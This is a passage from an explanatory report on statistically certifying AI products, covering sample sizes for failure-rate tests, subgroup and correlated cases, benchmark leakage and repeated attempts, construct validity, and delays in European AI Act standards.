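With a limit of 1% and an expected rate of 0.5%, this comes to about 1,990 cases. The denominator is the square of the difference between the product's rate and the limit, so a product that only just meets the limit needs a much larger test. At a true rate of 0.9%, the formula gives about 59,000 cases. A provider may spend less by improving a marginal product than by proving that it is good enough.

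False passes also matter more when most of the products submitted are bad. Suppose 100 cameras take the 299-case test, 90 with a miss rate of 1% and ten with a rate of 0.1%. On average, between four and five of the bad cameras and about seven of the good ones pass, so more than a third of those that pass are bad. The share rises further if providers can keep retaking the test. Kaur would set the strength of evidence by weighing the harm of releasing an unsafe product against the harm of a needless delay. A regulator who thinks the first is 100 times worse, and who initially considers true miss rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely, would need 915 cases without a miss. This is better than requiring 95% confidence for every product, though someone has to justify the figure of 100.

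### Testing subgroups

An average can hide a group at much higher risk, as with the forklift camera and dark clothing. Wiesbrock gives the example of a railway system that roughly meets its limit on average but misses dark-skinned people twice as often as the limit allows. Wiesbrock would require a system to reach the pass mark in each group separately.

Testing each group separately is right in principle, but it takes many more cases. With ten groups and a limit of 1%, the shortest test grows from 299 cases to 2,990. If the product must pass in every group, the confidence level doesn't need to rise, because a group with a failure rate above 1% still has at most a 5% chance of passing. However, good products become more likely to fail. A product with a true failure rate of 0.1% in every group, ten times better than required, has a 74% chance of passing in each group and therefore only a 5%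 chance of passing in all ten. A product with a rate of 0.5% would need nearly 40,000 cases in total to have an 80% chance of passing in all ten.

A group can also have too few test cases to support a pass or a fail. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles by the robotaxi company Waymo. The cars' crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was relatively small. The Austin figure is therefore only weak evidence about whether the cars are safe there. A test designer has to decide which groups matter enough to need their own pass mark, then collect extra cases from any of those groups that are rare.

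### Related cases

All these numbers are valid only if the cases are independent. Medical images often aren't, because several come from the same patient. If a system misreads one image of an unusual lung, it will probably misread another image of that lung too, so the second image adds less information than one from a different patient.

The usual correction divides the number of cases by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases per patient and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same patient. For 3,000 images from 300 patients, ten each, with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the images are worth about 545 independent ones. Collecting 100 images from each patient would increase the total to 30,000, but they would be worth only about 594, so the tester needs more patients. Similarly, the forklift company's 3,000 approaches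 would be worth far fewer independent ones if the same five employees had walked past the truck 600 times each.

Kaur warns that the correction is approximate and that testers should not simply put the reduced number into the Clopper-Pearson formula. A model that includes the correlation directly, such as the beta-binomial, is safer. The result also depends on what counts as one case. Kaur's example is Anthropic's published report on Claude 2, an older language model. The testers sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and found four prompts that produced an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Four in 328 gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate of such prompts. Users receive individual answers, however, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful ones among the 1,640. In Kaur's view, an expert who tries 100 prompts in a row, adjusting each to the last answer,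 has run one trial, not 100.

### When the harm is too rare to test

Direct testing becomes impractical when failures are as rare as road deaths. US drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock treat each mile as a test case and apply the zero-failure rule, dividing 3 by this rate to get a requirement of about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

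Even that would show only that the cars drive no worse than people. If they were 20% safer, a test with a 5% chance of a false pass and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet. By then the comparison would be out of date, since human drivers and their cars also change.

A larger fleet shortens the test. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculates that 10,000 cars could finish the basic test in six weeks. But a company with 10,000 cars on public roads has more or less launched its product. Waymo's safety analysis reached over 270 million driverless miles only at the end of June 2026, when the company was already operating in five metropolitan areas. Software changes also make miles driven by last year's version weaker evidence about this year's. Nessler and colleagues point out that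 any change to a model can make it worse as well as better, and that only a new statistical test can measure the effect.

Testers can learn sooner from less severe harms because these are more common. Kalra and Paddock put the zero-failure distance for reported injuries at 3.9 million miles. Waymo's figures to March 2026 imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death in 220.6 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 50. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. But the figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they are evidence about deaths only if the two fall together, which may not happen because a car could avoid most collisions and still handle the deadliest kind badly.

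### Ways round the limit

Testers who oversample dangerous cases have to weight the results to restore the true mix. Wiesbrock shows why the weights matter with a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and a customer who was promised 90% accuracy. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Both worked carefully, but the system passes the first test and fails the second. Weighting by the actual ratio in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, changes both results to 90.7%.

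For the forklift camera, suppose people in dark clothing make up 5% of approaches. A tester who stages 1,500 approaches with dark clothing and 1,500 without learns much more about the risky group than from the 150 dark-clothing approaches expected in a random sample of 3,000. If the camera misses 60 of the 1,500 people in dark clothing and nobody else, its overall miss rate is 0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 0% = 0.2%. If people in dark clothing actually make up 10% of approaches in real warehouses, the miss rate doubles to 0.4%. Weighting the results this way also changes the confidence bound, so the tester has to recalculate it. Weighting can't make up for a kind of case that the test left out.

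Wiesbrock proposes describing the operating domain of a driverless train as a probability model, with variables such as weather, track curves and signals, then drawing random cases from it and building them in a simulator. A simulator can run a million train approaches overnight, but relying on the results means assuming that the system fails there about as often as in reality, and on the same kinds of case. A million runs will measure the simulated failure rate very precisely, but not how far it differs from the real one. Testers can repeat some real cases in the simulator and compare the results, but when real failures are rare, they will have few to compare. Nessler and colleagues accept synthetic cases as part of a test if there is a precise mathematical argument for them, but a provider will find that argument hard to make for failures it has never seen.

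Another approach measures how close a system comes to failing. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want an authority to set an acceptable failure probability and a tool called RoMA to check whether a system meets it. RoMA makes many small random changes to an input and, for each one, records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. It fits a normal curve to these values, transforming them first if necessary, and uses the curve to estimate the probability that confidence in a wrong answer will cross a set threshold. It can therefore estimate the chance of a failure that nobody has observed. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, its estimates were within 1% of an exact calculation and took under 16 minutes instead of hours.

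The estimate depends on the curve being right far from most of the data, where there is little to check it against. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the assumption of a normal distribution doesn't always hold. The version for a whole category of inputs also starts from cases the network already gets right, so it measures how stable correct answers are, and a camera that never recognises kneeling people could do well on it.

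Testing components separately can take far fewer cases than testing them together, but almost all of the saving comes from assuming that they fail independently. Suppose the forklift has a camera and a radar, and each misses 1% of people. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in 10,000 approaches. Showing that rate directly with 95% confidence would take 29,956 approaches without a joint miss, whereas 299 approaches without a miss are enough to show that each sensor misses no more than 1%. Combining the two sensor results lowers the confidence to about 90%. If the radar misses half of the people that the camera misses, both miss 0.5% of people, which is 50 times the rate under independence. Wiesbrock sees the same weakness in risk analyses that overlook that lightning and storms tend to occur together.

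The company could test the assumption by trying the radar on people the camera missed. The radar would have to detect 29 such people without a miss to show that it misses at most 10% of them. If the camera misses 1% of people, finding those 29 takes about 2,900 approaches. The two sensors together would then miss at most 0.1%, but testing that claim directly takes 2,995 approaches, only about 100 more.

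## Why is a published benchmark not yet a certification test?

The calculations for the forklift camera assume that the tester draws cases at random from the situations the camera will encounter, and that nobody who built the camera has seen those cases. Published benchmarks usually meet neither condition, because their creators tend to use whatever cases they can find or write, and any developer can download the cases.

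### Comparing methods and judging products

Nessler and colleagues argue that people who want to certify products with benchmarks confuse comparing research methods with evaluating finished products. A researcher who invents a new way to train image classifiers wants to know whether it beats the old way. Researchers use the same test images, and often the same training images, so that a difference in scores reflects the method. The model may never be used outside the laboratory. A certifier has to judge whether one finished product works well enough for a particular use. The product's developer may add artificial training cases, or more examples of whatever the product gets wrong. These additions would spoil a research comparison, but Nessler and colleagues consider them legitimate engineering because they can improve the product.

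The same tricks make a fixed test set unreliable. Suppose the committee behind the forklift standard publishes 3,000 video clips and certifies any camera that misses at most eight people in them. One maker's camera misses 40. Its engineers study those 40 clips, film similar scenes, add them to the training data and try again. Now the camera misses five. It has improved on the 3,000 clips and perhaps a little in warehouses, but nobody can say how much. Nessler and colleagues conclude that once a fixed test set matters commercially, nobody can rule out that information from it has reached the training process. They call it a fallacy to think experts could assemble a fixed set representative enough for certification.

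For certification, Nessler and colleagues would require three things: a defined operating domain, pass marks based on risk, and fresh cases that a tester draws at random after training has finished. Drawing the cases after training is the main protection against leakage, because a scene that had not yet happened when the maker finished training cannot be in the training data. It can still be too similar to the training data, for example if the tester films in the same warehouse as the maker, so Nessler and colleagues also rule out test cases that correlate with the training data.

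Their position paper argues from statistical theory and does not measure how often benchmarks go wrong. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, later collected evidence in a review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025). *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* started from well-cited critical papers, then traced the papers they cited and the papers that cited them. It gathered about 100 studies from 2014 to 2024 whose main subject was the shortcomings of benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later. It sorted the criticisms into nine overlapping groups, including poor documentation, narrow scope, commercial pressure and gaming. Because the review covered only criticism, it can't show what share of benchmarks is faulty, but it is a useful catalogue of what can go wrong. For certification, the most serious problems are leakage, repeated attempts and tests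 that don't measure what their names suggest.

### Leakage

Language models are especially prone to leakage because developers train them on vast amounts of web text, where benchmark questions circulate with their answers. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 test of OpenAI's GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a website for programming competitions. The model regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September 2021, but none of the easy ones added later. The obvious explanation is that it had memorised the earlier problems.

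*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides more direct evidence from four base models, which are language models that have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to write out other questions from the same test set that were not in the prompt, along with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the whole question and its reference answer matched. By this measure, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, including a typing error from the original in one case.

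Recalculating each model's scores on 20 benchmarks, with every leaked question marked wrong, lowered ERNIE's average from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. The corrected scores are inexact. They may be too low, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked questions anyway, or too high, because a model can have seen a question without reciting it. But a buyer who chose the top model in the original ranking would have picked the one with the most leakage.

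Hiding the marking scheme from the model does not help if the scheme has already leaked. One task in the Terminal-Bench benchmark asks for a harmony in the style of Bach, and a hidden test checks that each voice stays within a certain range. When the researchers asked the model Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges, which the task had never mentioned. It also stated hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge made these counts, so they are approximate.

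Leakage was a problem before language models. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found it in hundreds of machine-learning papers from many fields. Certifiers can't rely on providers to report it. In a study cited by Eriksson and colleagues, only 9 of 30 models came with information on the overlap between training and test data. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns that regulators who approve systems based on contaminated benchmarks are relying on unsound evidence.

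### Repeated attempts

Even with fresh cases, a version whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If its maker puts 20 such versions through independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The maker can sell that version with a certificate without telling buyers about the other 19.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found something similar on Chatbot Arena, then the leading public ranking of chatbots. Visitors type a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. The paper examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that a few companies could test many unreleased variants in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models.

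To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena, the organisation that runs the ranking, replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, and that any provider may submit as many private variants as capacity allows. The margins do overlap, but this supports the criticism, because a company that publishes the best of many scores benefits from this noise. With a margin of about 21 points either way, the best of 27 identical models would on average score roughly 20 points too high. Several of the critics work for Cohere, which competes in the ranking, though this doesn't affect the arithmetic. Under rules updated in April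 2026, Arena requires the provider of an unreleased model to promise public access within two weeks of the score's release. This helps users get the model that earned the score, but the provider may still have picked that model from many variants.

Developers who learn from each benchmark result can raise their scores much more than luck would. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 20,000 artificial cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and one of two random labels. They used half of the cases as training data and half as a test set. Because the labels were random, no classifier could be right more than half the time on new cases. A simulated analyst picked attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, kept those whose correlation also held in the test set, and combined 500 of them into a classifier.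 This classifier appeared to be right over 63% of the time on the same test set. The analyst had used the test set only to check ideas, much as developers do when they consult a leaderboard between versions.

### Tests that measure something else

Even a secret test that is used only once can measure the wrong thing. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it claims to measure. Eriksson and colleagues describe a model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy. Most of the X-rays of collapsed lungs also showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors use to treat the condition, and the model had learned to recognise the drain. Its performance dropped by over 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. Such a system would be least reliable for untreated patients, who need it most.

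Fresh random cases from the hospital's archive would not have exposed this fault, because they would have shown the same drains. To expose it, the tester would have had to define the operating domain as patients not yet treated. Random sampling therefore protects a test's validity only if the tester defines the domain correctly.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how often the designers of language-model benchmarks deal with such problems. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and selected, partly with a language model, 445 that introduced a benchmark. 29 experts reviewed these using a common scheme. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark measured, but experts would dispute almost half of those definitions. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete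 real-world tasks.

Even more important for certification, only 17.1% of the benchmarks drew any of their questions at random from a defined set of tasks, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without random sampling, a tester can't calculate how far a score will carry over to real use. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that pupils sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the sums easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how the model will do with larger numbers. The percentages are approximate, because reviewers who assessed the same papers agreed only moderately and the search left out tests that companies develop in-house. However, such errors are far too small to explain the gap between 17% and what certification needs.

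A follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), tested validity by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing the resulting rankings. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank the models in a similar order, but safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

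Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement doesn't prove the benchmarks are badly made, since a word like "bias" can cover several different things. Even so, a certificate for "low bias" would still depend on which benchmark the certifier chose.

Levy and Perl cite evidence that changing only the format of a prompt made leading language models switch between refusing harmful requests and complying with them in 5–20% of cases. They conclude that certification by benchmark can approve unsafe systems. This is a fair objection to a test that uses a single format, but a tester who sampled prompts from real use would include different formats in roughly the proportions that users do.

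Products with a single task are less vulnerable to these problems. When a forklift camera misses a person in a test, the tester observes the dangerous failure directly and doesn't need to infer it.

### Sealing and refreshing the cases

The simplest answer to leakage is a sealed test set, which NIST already uses to test face recognition. But if the test is secret, outsiders can't check whether the labels are right, and a provider that fails can't examine the cases to dispute the result. The Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025), a summary of its review, says that a benchmark needs to be transparent and well documented before anyone relies on it. A certifier can meet much of this requirement by publishing the sampling procedure, the scoring rules and a few sample cases while keeping the rest secret.

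Keeping test cases sealed is hardest when a product runs on the provider's own servers, because the tester has to send the cases there. Singh and colleagues point out that companies that host their own models for Chatbot Arena can collect every prompt that visitors send to them. A contract can forbid the provider from keeping the test cases, but a tester would struggle to verify that the provider had deleted them. Sealed cases also go out of date as clothes, trucks and warehouses change.

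Replacing the cases regularly helps with both problems. *MMBench-Live* (2026), for example, is a continually updated benchmark for models that handle images and text. New cases cost money, though, and scores from different years are harder to compare because one batch may be easier than another. Comparability is a bigger problem for rankings than for certificates. If each batch is a random sample from the same operating domain, a pass mark of 0.5% missed people means the same thing every year.

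An easier measure is to put a unique string of characters in every published benchmark file, so that developers can filter those files out of their training data. This protects against accidental training on the benchmark, but only if developers use the filter.

### Limiting attempts

New cases don't prevent lucky passes, so a certifier also has to control the number of attempts. Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to publish every result permanently and to limit each provider to testing, for example, three variants at a time. Many competitions already restrict how often entrants can submit and how precisely they see their scores. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) call such measures "poorly understood heuristics" and propose a leaderboard algorithm with mathematical guarantees.

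For a pass/fail test, a certifier can allow for repeated attempts by making each test stricter. If it allows three attempts, it can set each test so that a version at the limit passes 1.67% of the time instead of 5%, which keeps the chance of a false pass over all three attempts to at most 5%. With a limit of 1%, this raises the shortest possible test from 299 cases without a failure to 408. The certifier can use the same sealed cases each time, provided that the maker learns only that a version failed. The maker's next version can then depend on that failure, which the stricter tests already allow for, but not on the particular cases.

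The drawback is that a maker whose camera fails has to find the fault without knowing which people it missed. Certifiers would also need a shared register of attempts, since a maker could otherwise take a rejected camera to another certifier. Updates after a pass complicate the calculation, because the maker can then build on successes as well as failures. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) develops procedures for this situation in medicine, where good test data is scarce and the US regulator has been looking for ways to let companies update approved software.

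Developers who want more feedback can use the reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues. A holdout is a set of cases kept out of training. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a version's score on the training data with its score on the holdout. If the two scores are close, it returns the training score, so the developer learns only that they roughly agree. If they differ, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and counts the query against a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, the developer gets no more answers. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result of 63%.

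Thresholdout is more suitable for development than for certification, because its answers in that experiment could be off by up to four percentage points. That is far too coarse for a camera that may miss only 0.5% of people. The mathematical guarantee also requires a lot of data. By the formula, getting answers accurate to within one percentage point for 20 versions with 95% confidence takes over 100 million cases, even with the smallest possible budget. Dwork and colleagues do not intend these worst-case figures for practical use, and their experiment worked with a holdout of 10,000.

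### Fresh cases for every product

Nessler and colleagues would avoid the reuse problem by drawing a new sample for each product. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already recommends a separate clinical study of each device in its non-binding 2022 guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images. Under the guidance, the company should fix the outcome measures and scoring before the study starts, and the patients should represent the intended population or come from it. The FDA accepts that a study in ordinary clinical conditions may need too many patients if the disease is rare, in which case the company may be able to use a set of past cases with extra examples of the disease.

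The main drawback is the effort required, which Nessler and colleagues admit is large and call inevitable in many applications that need high confidence. Every update requires more testing, and they accept that companies that update their models frequently can't test every version as rigorously as the first. They suggest that a small number of controlled updates could be acceptable before the next full assessment, but don't say how many. Testing on random samples of ordinary use also shows little about how a product handles deliberate attacks, which need separate tests.

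Their case against fixed test sets is strongest for published sets and for sealed sets that give detailed feedback. It is weaker for a sealed set with a strict limit on attempts and only pass-or-fail feedback. Such a set can validly test several versions of a product if its cases are a random sample from the product's operating domain.

### The case for fixed tests

Fixed tests still have advantages. They are cheap and quick enough for developers to run throughout development. Anyone can repeat a published test, so outsiders can find mistakes in the labels or in a company's reported score. Comparisons are fairer when every product is tested on the same cases. If two forklift cameras are tested on different samples of 3,000 approaches, one may score higher just because more people in its sample wore bright clothing.

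Leakage also matters less when a product fails. A camera that misses kneeling people in published clips has a fault, even if its maker has seen the clips. Passing is much weaker evidence that the camera works, because the maker may have trained it on those clips. A certifier could therefore use a published benchmark as a cheap entry test to reject the worst products, and use fresh cases only on those that pass.

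The table lists what has to change before a research benchmark can support a certificate.

| Typical research benchmark | What a certificate needs |
|---|---|
| Tests a general ability, such as reasoning | Counts the failures that matter in one intended use |
| Uses cases that were easy to find or write | Uses a random sample from a defined operating domain |
| Publishes its cases | Keeps them sealed, or draws them after training has finished |
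| Ranks systems by score | Applies a pass mark derived from risk, with a margin for chance |
| Allows unlimited attempts | Limits and records attempts, with stricter tests to allow for them |
| Gives a score to one version of a model | Covers the version on sale, with a new test after significant changes |

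## How does a benchmark become a standard?

A research group can change its own benchmark quickly, but once the benchmark becomes a standard, only a committee can change it, and makers, buyers and regulators in many countries rely on the same version. One set of robot tests has gone from workshop to published standard, but most standards for measuring AI products are still drafts.

### Rescue robots

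NIST began building obstacle courses for search-and-rescue robots around 2000, and the RoboCup Rescue competition soon adopted them. The courses imitated parts of a collapsed building, with ramps, stairs and fields of wooden blocks. Because NIST used cheap timber, a team that lost could rebuild the course at home and practise on it.

A robot that does well in a competition isn't necessarily useful to a fire brigade. With funding from the US Department of Homeland Security, NIST asked disaster-response teams what they needed robots to do, and the teams listed more than 100 requirements. NIST researchers tried tests with robot makers and rescuers at training sites, then took the ones that worked to ASTM International, a US-based standards organisation. ASTM published several as standard test methods in 2011, including E2827 for sloping ramps and E2828 for "stepfields", which are beds of wooden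 blocks of different heights.

Early stepfields had irregular patterns, which was fine when every robot crossed the same field on the same day. The ASTM standard uses a fixed, symmetrical pattern so that a laboratory in Japan can build the same obstacle as one in Maryland. It also specifies the robot's path and keeps the operator out of sight of the course.

ASTM's methods have no pass mark. A fire brigade decides how many laps a robot must complete, and how reliably. This suited buyers who knew the work and could choose their own limits. Ten laps without a failure support only the claim that the robot fails on at most 26% of laps, by the same calculation as for the forklift camera. Most of the robots were remote-controlled, so the case is more useful as an example of how a test becomes a standard than of how to test machine learning.

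These methods each test a narrow ability, such as crossing a ramp. RoCKIn, an EU-funded competition for home and factory robots, distinguished "task benchmarks" from "functionality benchmarks". A task benchmark might require a robot to answer the door and deal with each visitor properly, while a functionality benchmark might only test whether it can recognise objects. Functionality benchmarks are easier to copy and help engineers locate a fault. But a robot can pass every one of them and still fail the task, for example by recognising the postman and then blocking the doorway. A forklift standard would need both kinds, with one test of whether the camera detects people and another of whether the truck stops in time.

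### The formal route

The details differ between organisations, but a European standard normally goes through these steps:

1. **Proposal.** A national standards body or a technical committee proposes a project, and the members decide whether to take it on. For a harmonised standard, the European Commission starts the process with a formal request.
2. **Working draft.** Experts in a working group write the text and comment on each other's versions.
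3. **Public enquiry.** National standards bodies publish the draft, collect comments from anyone who wants to send them, and vote.
4. **Formal vote.** The committee revises the text, and the national bodies vote on the final version.
5. **Publication.** The national bodies adopt the standard unchanged. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) has members in 34 countries.

For a harmonised standard, European Commission officials must also check the finished text against the law and the original request, as the Commission explains in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. If they are satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal. The European Parliament or a member state can object later, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

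A draft on how AI systems should log events gives an idea of the pace. According to iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*, a catalogue entry that includes part of the text, the draft went out for enquiry on 28 May 2026. The due date for that stage was 12 February 2025, and publication is expected on 30 May 2027. The draft also relies on three other documents that were unpublished when it came out, so if one is late, it can delay the rest.

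### What consensus does to a test

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from any major interest on important points. It doesn't require unanimity, but a determined minority can greatly slow a project.

Turning a benchmark into a standard can improve the test. Suppose a camera maker times detection from when a person enters the picture to when a box appears on the screen. A warehouse operator would stop the clock when the driver hears the alarm, which might be half a second later. Nobody has to agree on the endpoint in a private benchmark, but a standards committee has to choose one, so the published test will mean the same thing to both.

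Reaching consensus takes time and often makes a standard less precise. Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides from the secretariat of the European AI committee, describes consensus as crucial to quality but slow, and adds that many of the committee's experts are new to writing standards. Committees can also find it easiest to agree on wording that requires little of anyone. For example, hardly anyone could object to the advice in ISO's earth-moving standard to minimise false alarms, but it is too imprecise for a laboratory to fail a product on it.

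### Standards for measuring AI

ISO/IEC TS 4213, published in 2022, is the main finished document on measuring how well machine-learning systems classify things. It covers metrics such as precision and recall, and statistical tests for comparing classifiers. The standard due to replace it also covers regression (predicting a number) and clustering (sorting similar cases into groups). The AI Standards Hub describes a separate project, ISO/IEC 23282, on measuring the quality of language systems' results.

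The table is based mainly on Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (July 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Classification performance | Published in 2022, revision under way |
| ISO/IEC 4213 | Classification, regression, clustering and recommendation | In development |
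| ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluation of language systems | In development |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluation of computer-vision systems | In development |
| prEN 18283 | Measuring and managing bias | In development |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Robustness of neural networks | Published |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Testing of AI systems | In development |

The Commission had asked for standards on accuracy and robustness, but the status of the European standard covering them is less clear. An earlier data sheet from Portail Qualité listed it as prEN 18229-2, the second part of a "trustworthiness framework". By July 2026 the framework had three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight, and the sheet listed no major project with accuracy or robustness in its title.

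European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that one of the requested harmonised standards had been published and the rest were still in development. A company testing a forklift camera against a European standard for computer vision would therefore have had only a draft to work from. It could have borrowed the test procedure for earth-moving machinery, but that was written for construction sites, not warehouse aisles.

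### The late European standards

The Commission asked for standards to support the AI Act in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. It gave CEN and its sister organisation for electrical standards, CENELEC, until April 2025 to deliver them. The two organisations had set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021. By September 2024 they were reporting significant delays, and the Commission issued a new request in June 2025.

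The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) gives the new deadline as 31 August 2025. The Parliament's briefing also gives August 2025, but the slides that the Council of the EU circulated give August 2026. The Act's rules for high-risk systems were then due to apply in August 2026, which may explain the error.

The real deadline, 69 days after the Commission adopted the request, was barely realistic for ten areas of work ranging from risk management to cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC had two months just to submit an updated work plan, and they missed that deadline too.

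In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, which their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes as exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments. If a draft did well in the public enquiry, it could skip the formal vote. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

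Skipping the formal vote saves months, but under these rules the committee deals with comments from the enquiry only in the next version. The 2024 draft of TR 42106, for example, mixed up false positives and false negatives. If a reader reported such a mistake during the enquiry, the committee would normally correct it before the formal vote. On the fast route, it could stay in the published standard until the next edition. This is a serious drawback for a document that tells companies how to calculate a metric.

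The AI Act also allows the Commission to write its own technical rules, called "common specifications", if suitable standards don't exist. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* that officials had told EU lawmakers there was not enough time or money for this. At a committee meeting in Copenhagen that November, the Commission again stressed how urgent the overdue standards were, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were missing.

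The first to arrive was EN 18286, which CEN and CENELEC adopted on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. It seems to have taken the longer route, since the logging draft refers to it as a final draft, the version that goes to a formal vote. The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. (The Parliament's briefing gives October as the month of publication, which fits the citation and not the standard itself.)

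CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard sets requirements for the quality management system of any organisation that provides AI systems, in any sector. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers how a company organises its work, not how well a particular product performs.

The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, three months before the expected publication date of the logging standard. Unless the fast route leads to earlier publication, the Commission will probably have to extend the request again.

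### Should a standard contain a pass mark?

A standard can set a limit, such as a maximum miss rate, or it can tell the provider how to choose one. The Commission's request leans towards the second approach. It calls for standards that require providers to select, declare and reliably measure metrics and levels of accuracy, taking the risks into account. "Accuracy" here means how well a system performs its intended task, so the share of correct answers is only one possible metric. The standards need to set metrics for particular kinds of system only "where justified".

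The logging draft is an example of a rule without a number. If a harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until someone could identify the harm and trace its cause. That might take a few weeks for a forklift accident but years for an unfair hiring system.

The best argument for leaving numbers out of a standard is that the right limit depends on the use. In the earlier calculation, danger arose in 1 of every 100 uses of the forklift, and the camera could miss at most 1% of people. In a busier warehouse, where danger arises in 1 of every 20 uses, the same formula gives a limit of 0.2%. A 1% limit would be five times too lenient for the busier warehouse, while a 0.2% limit would exclude cameras that are adequate for the quieter warehouse. The problem is worse for the European standards, which also have to cover face recognition and the sorting of job applications.

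Numerical limits also go out of date. A limit that was demanding when the committee began work may be easy to meet by the time it publishes the standard, and an easy limit does harm if makers treat it as a target. Committees can revise their limits, but the delays of the past three years suggest that revisions may also be late.

A provider who chooses the limit also chooses the figures behind it. A maker could assume that danger arises only once in 1,000 uses, and the formula would then allow its camera to miss 10% of people. If the standard requires only a calculation and a declaration, this camera conforms, and so does a rival that misses 0.5%. The workers on foot will probably never see the declared figures. A careful buyer will compare them, but many buyers will see that both products meet the standard and take the cheaper one.

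The rescue robots are a poor precedent here. ASTM could leave the pass mark to fire brigades because they both bought and used the robots, and a bad choice put their own staff at risk, but a job applicant whom a computer rejects has no say in how accurate the system should be.

Much of the disagreement disappears when a standard covers only one type of product, as ISO's standard for earth-moving machinery does. The Commission's request allows for such standards in particular sectors and mentions biometric systems, such as face recognition, as a possible subject. But at the pace so far, writing one for every high-risk use would take many years.

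In the meantime, general standards could set numerical requirements for the evidence without setting a maximum miss rate. For example, a standard could require that the 95% upper confidence bound stay below the provider's declared limit, and that the provider measure how often danger arises in ordinary use. The maker of the 10% camera would then have to show, with records from real warehouses, that danger arises in no more than one in 1,000 uses. These requirements wouldn't settle how much risk is tolerable, but they would stop companies from passing on the basis of an assumed rate of danger.

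### Who writes the standards?

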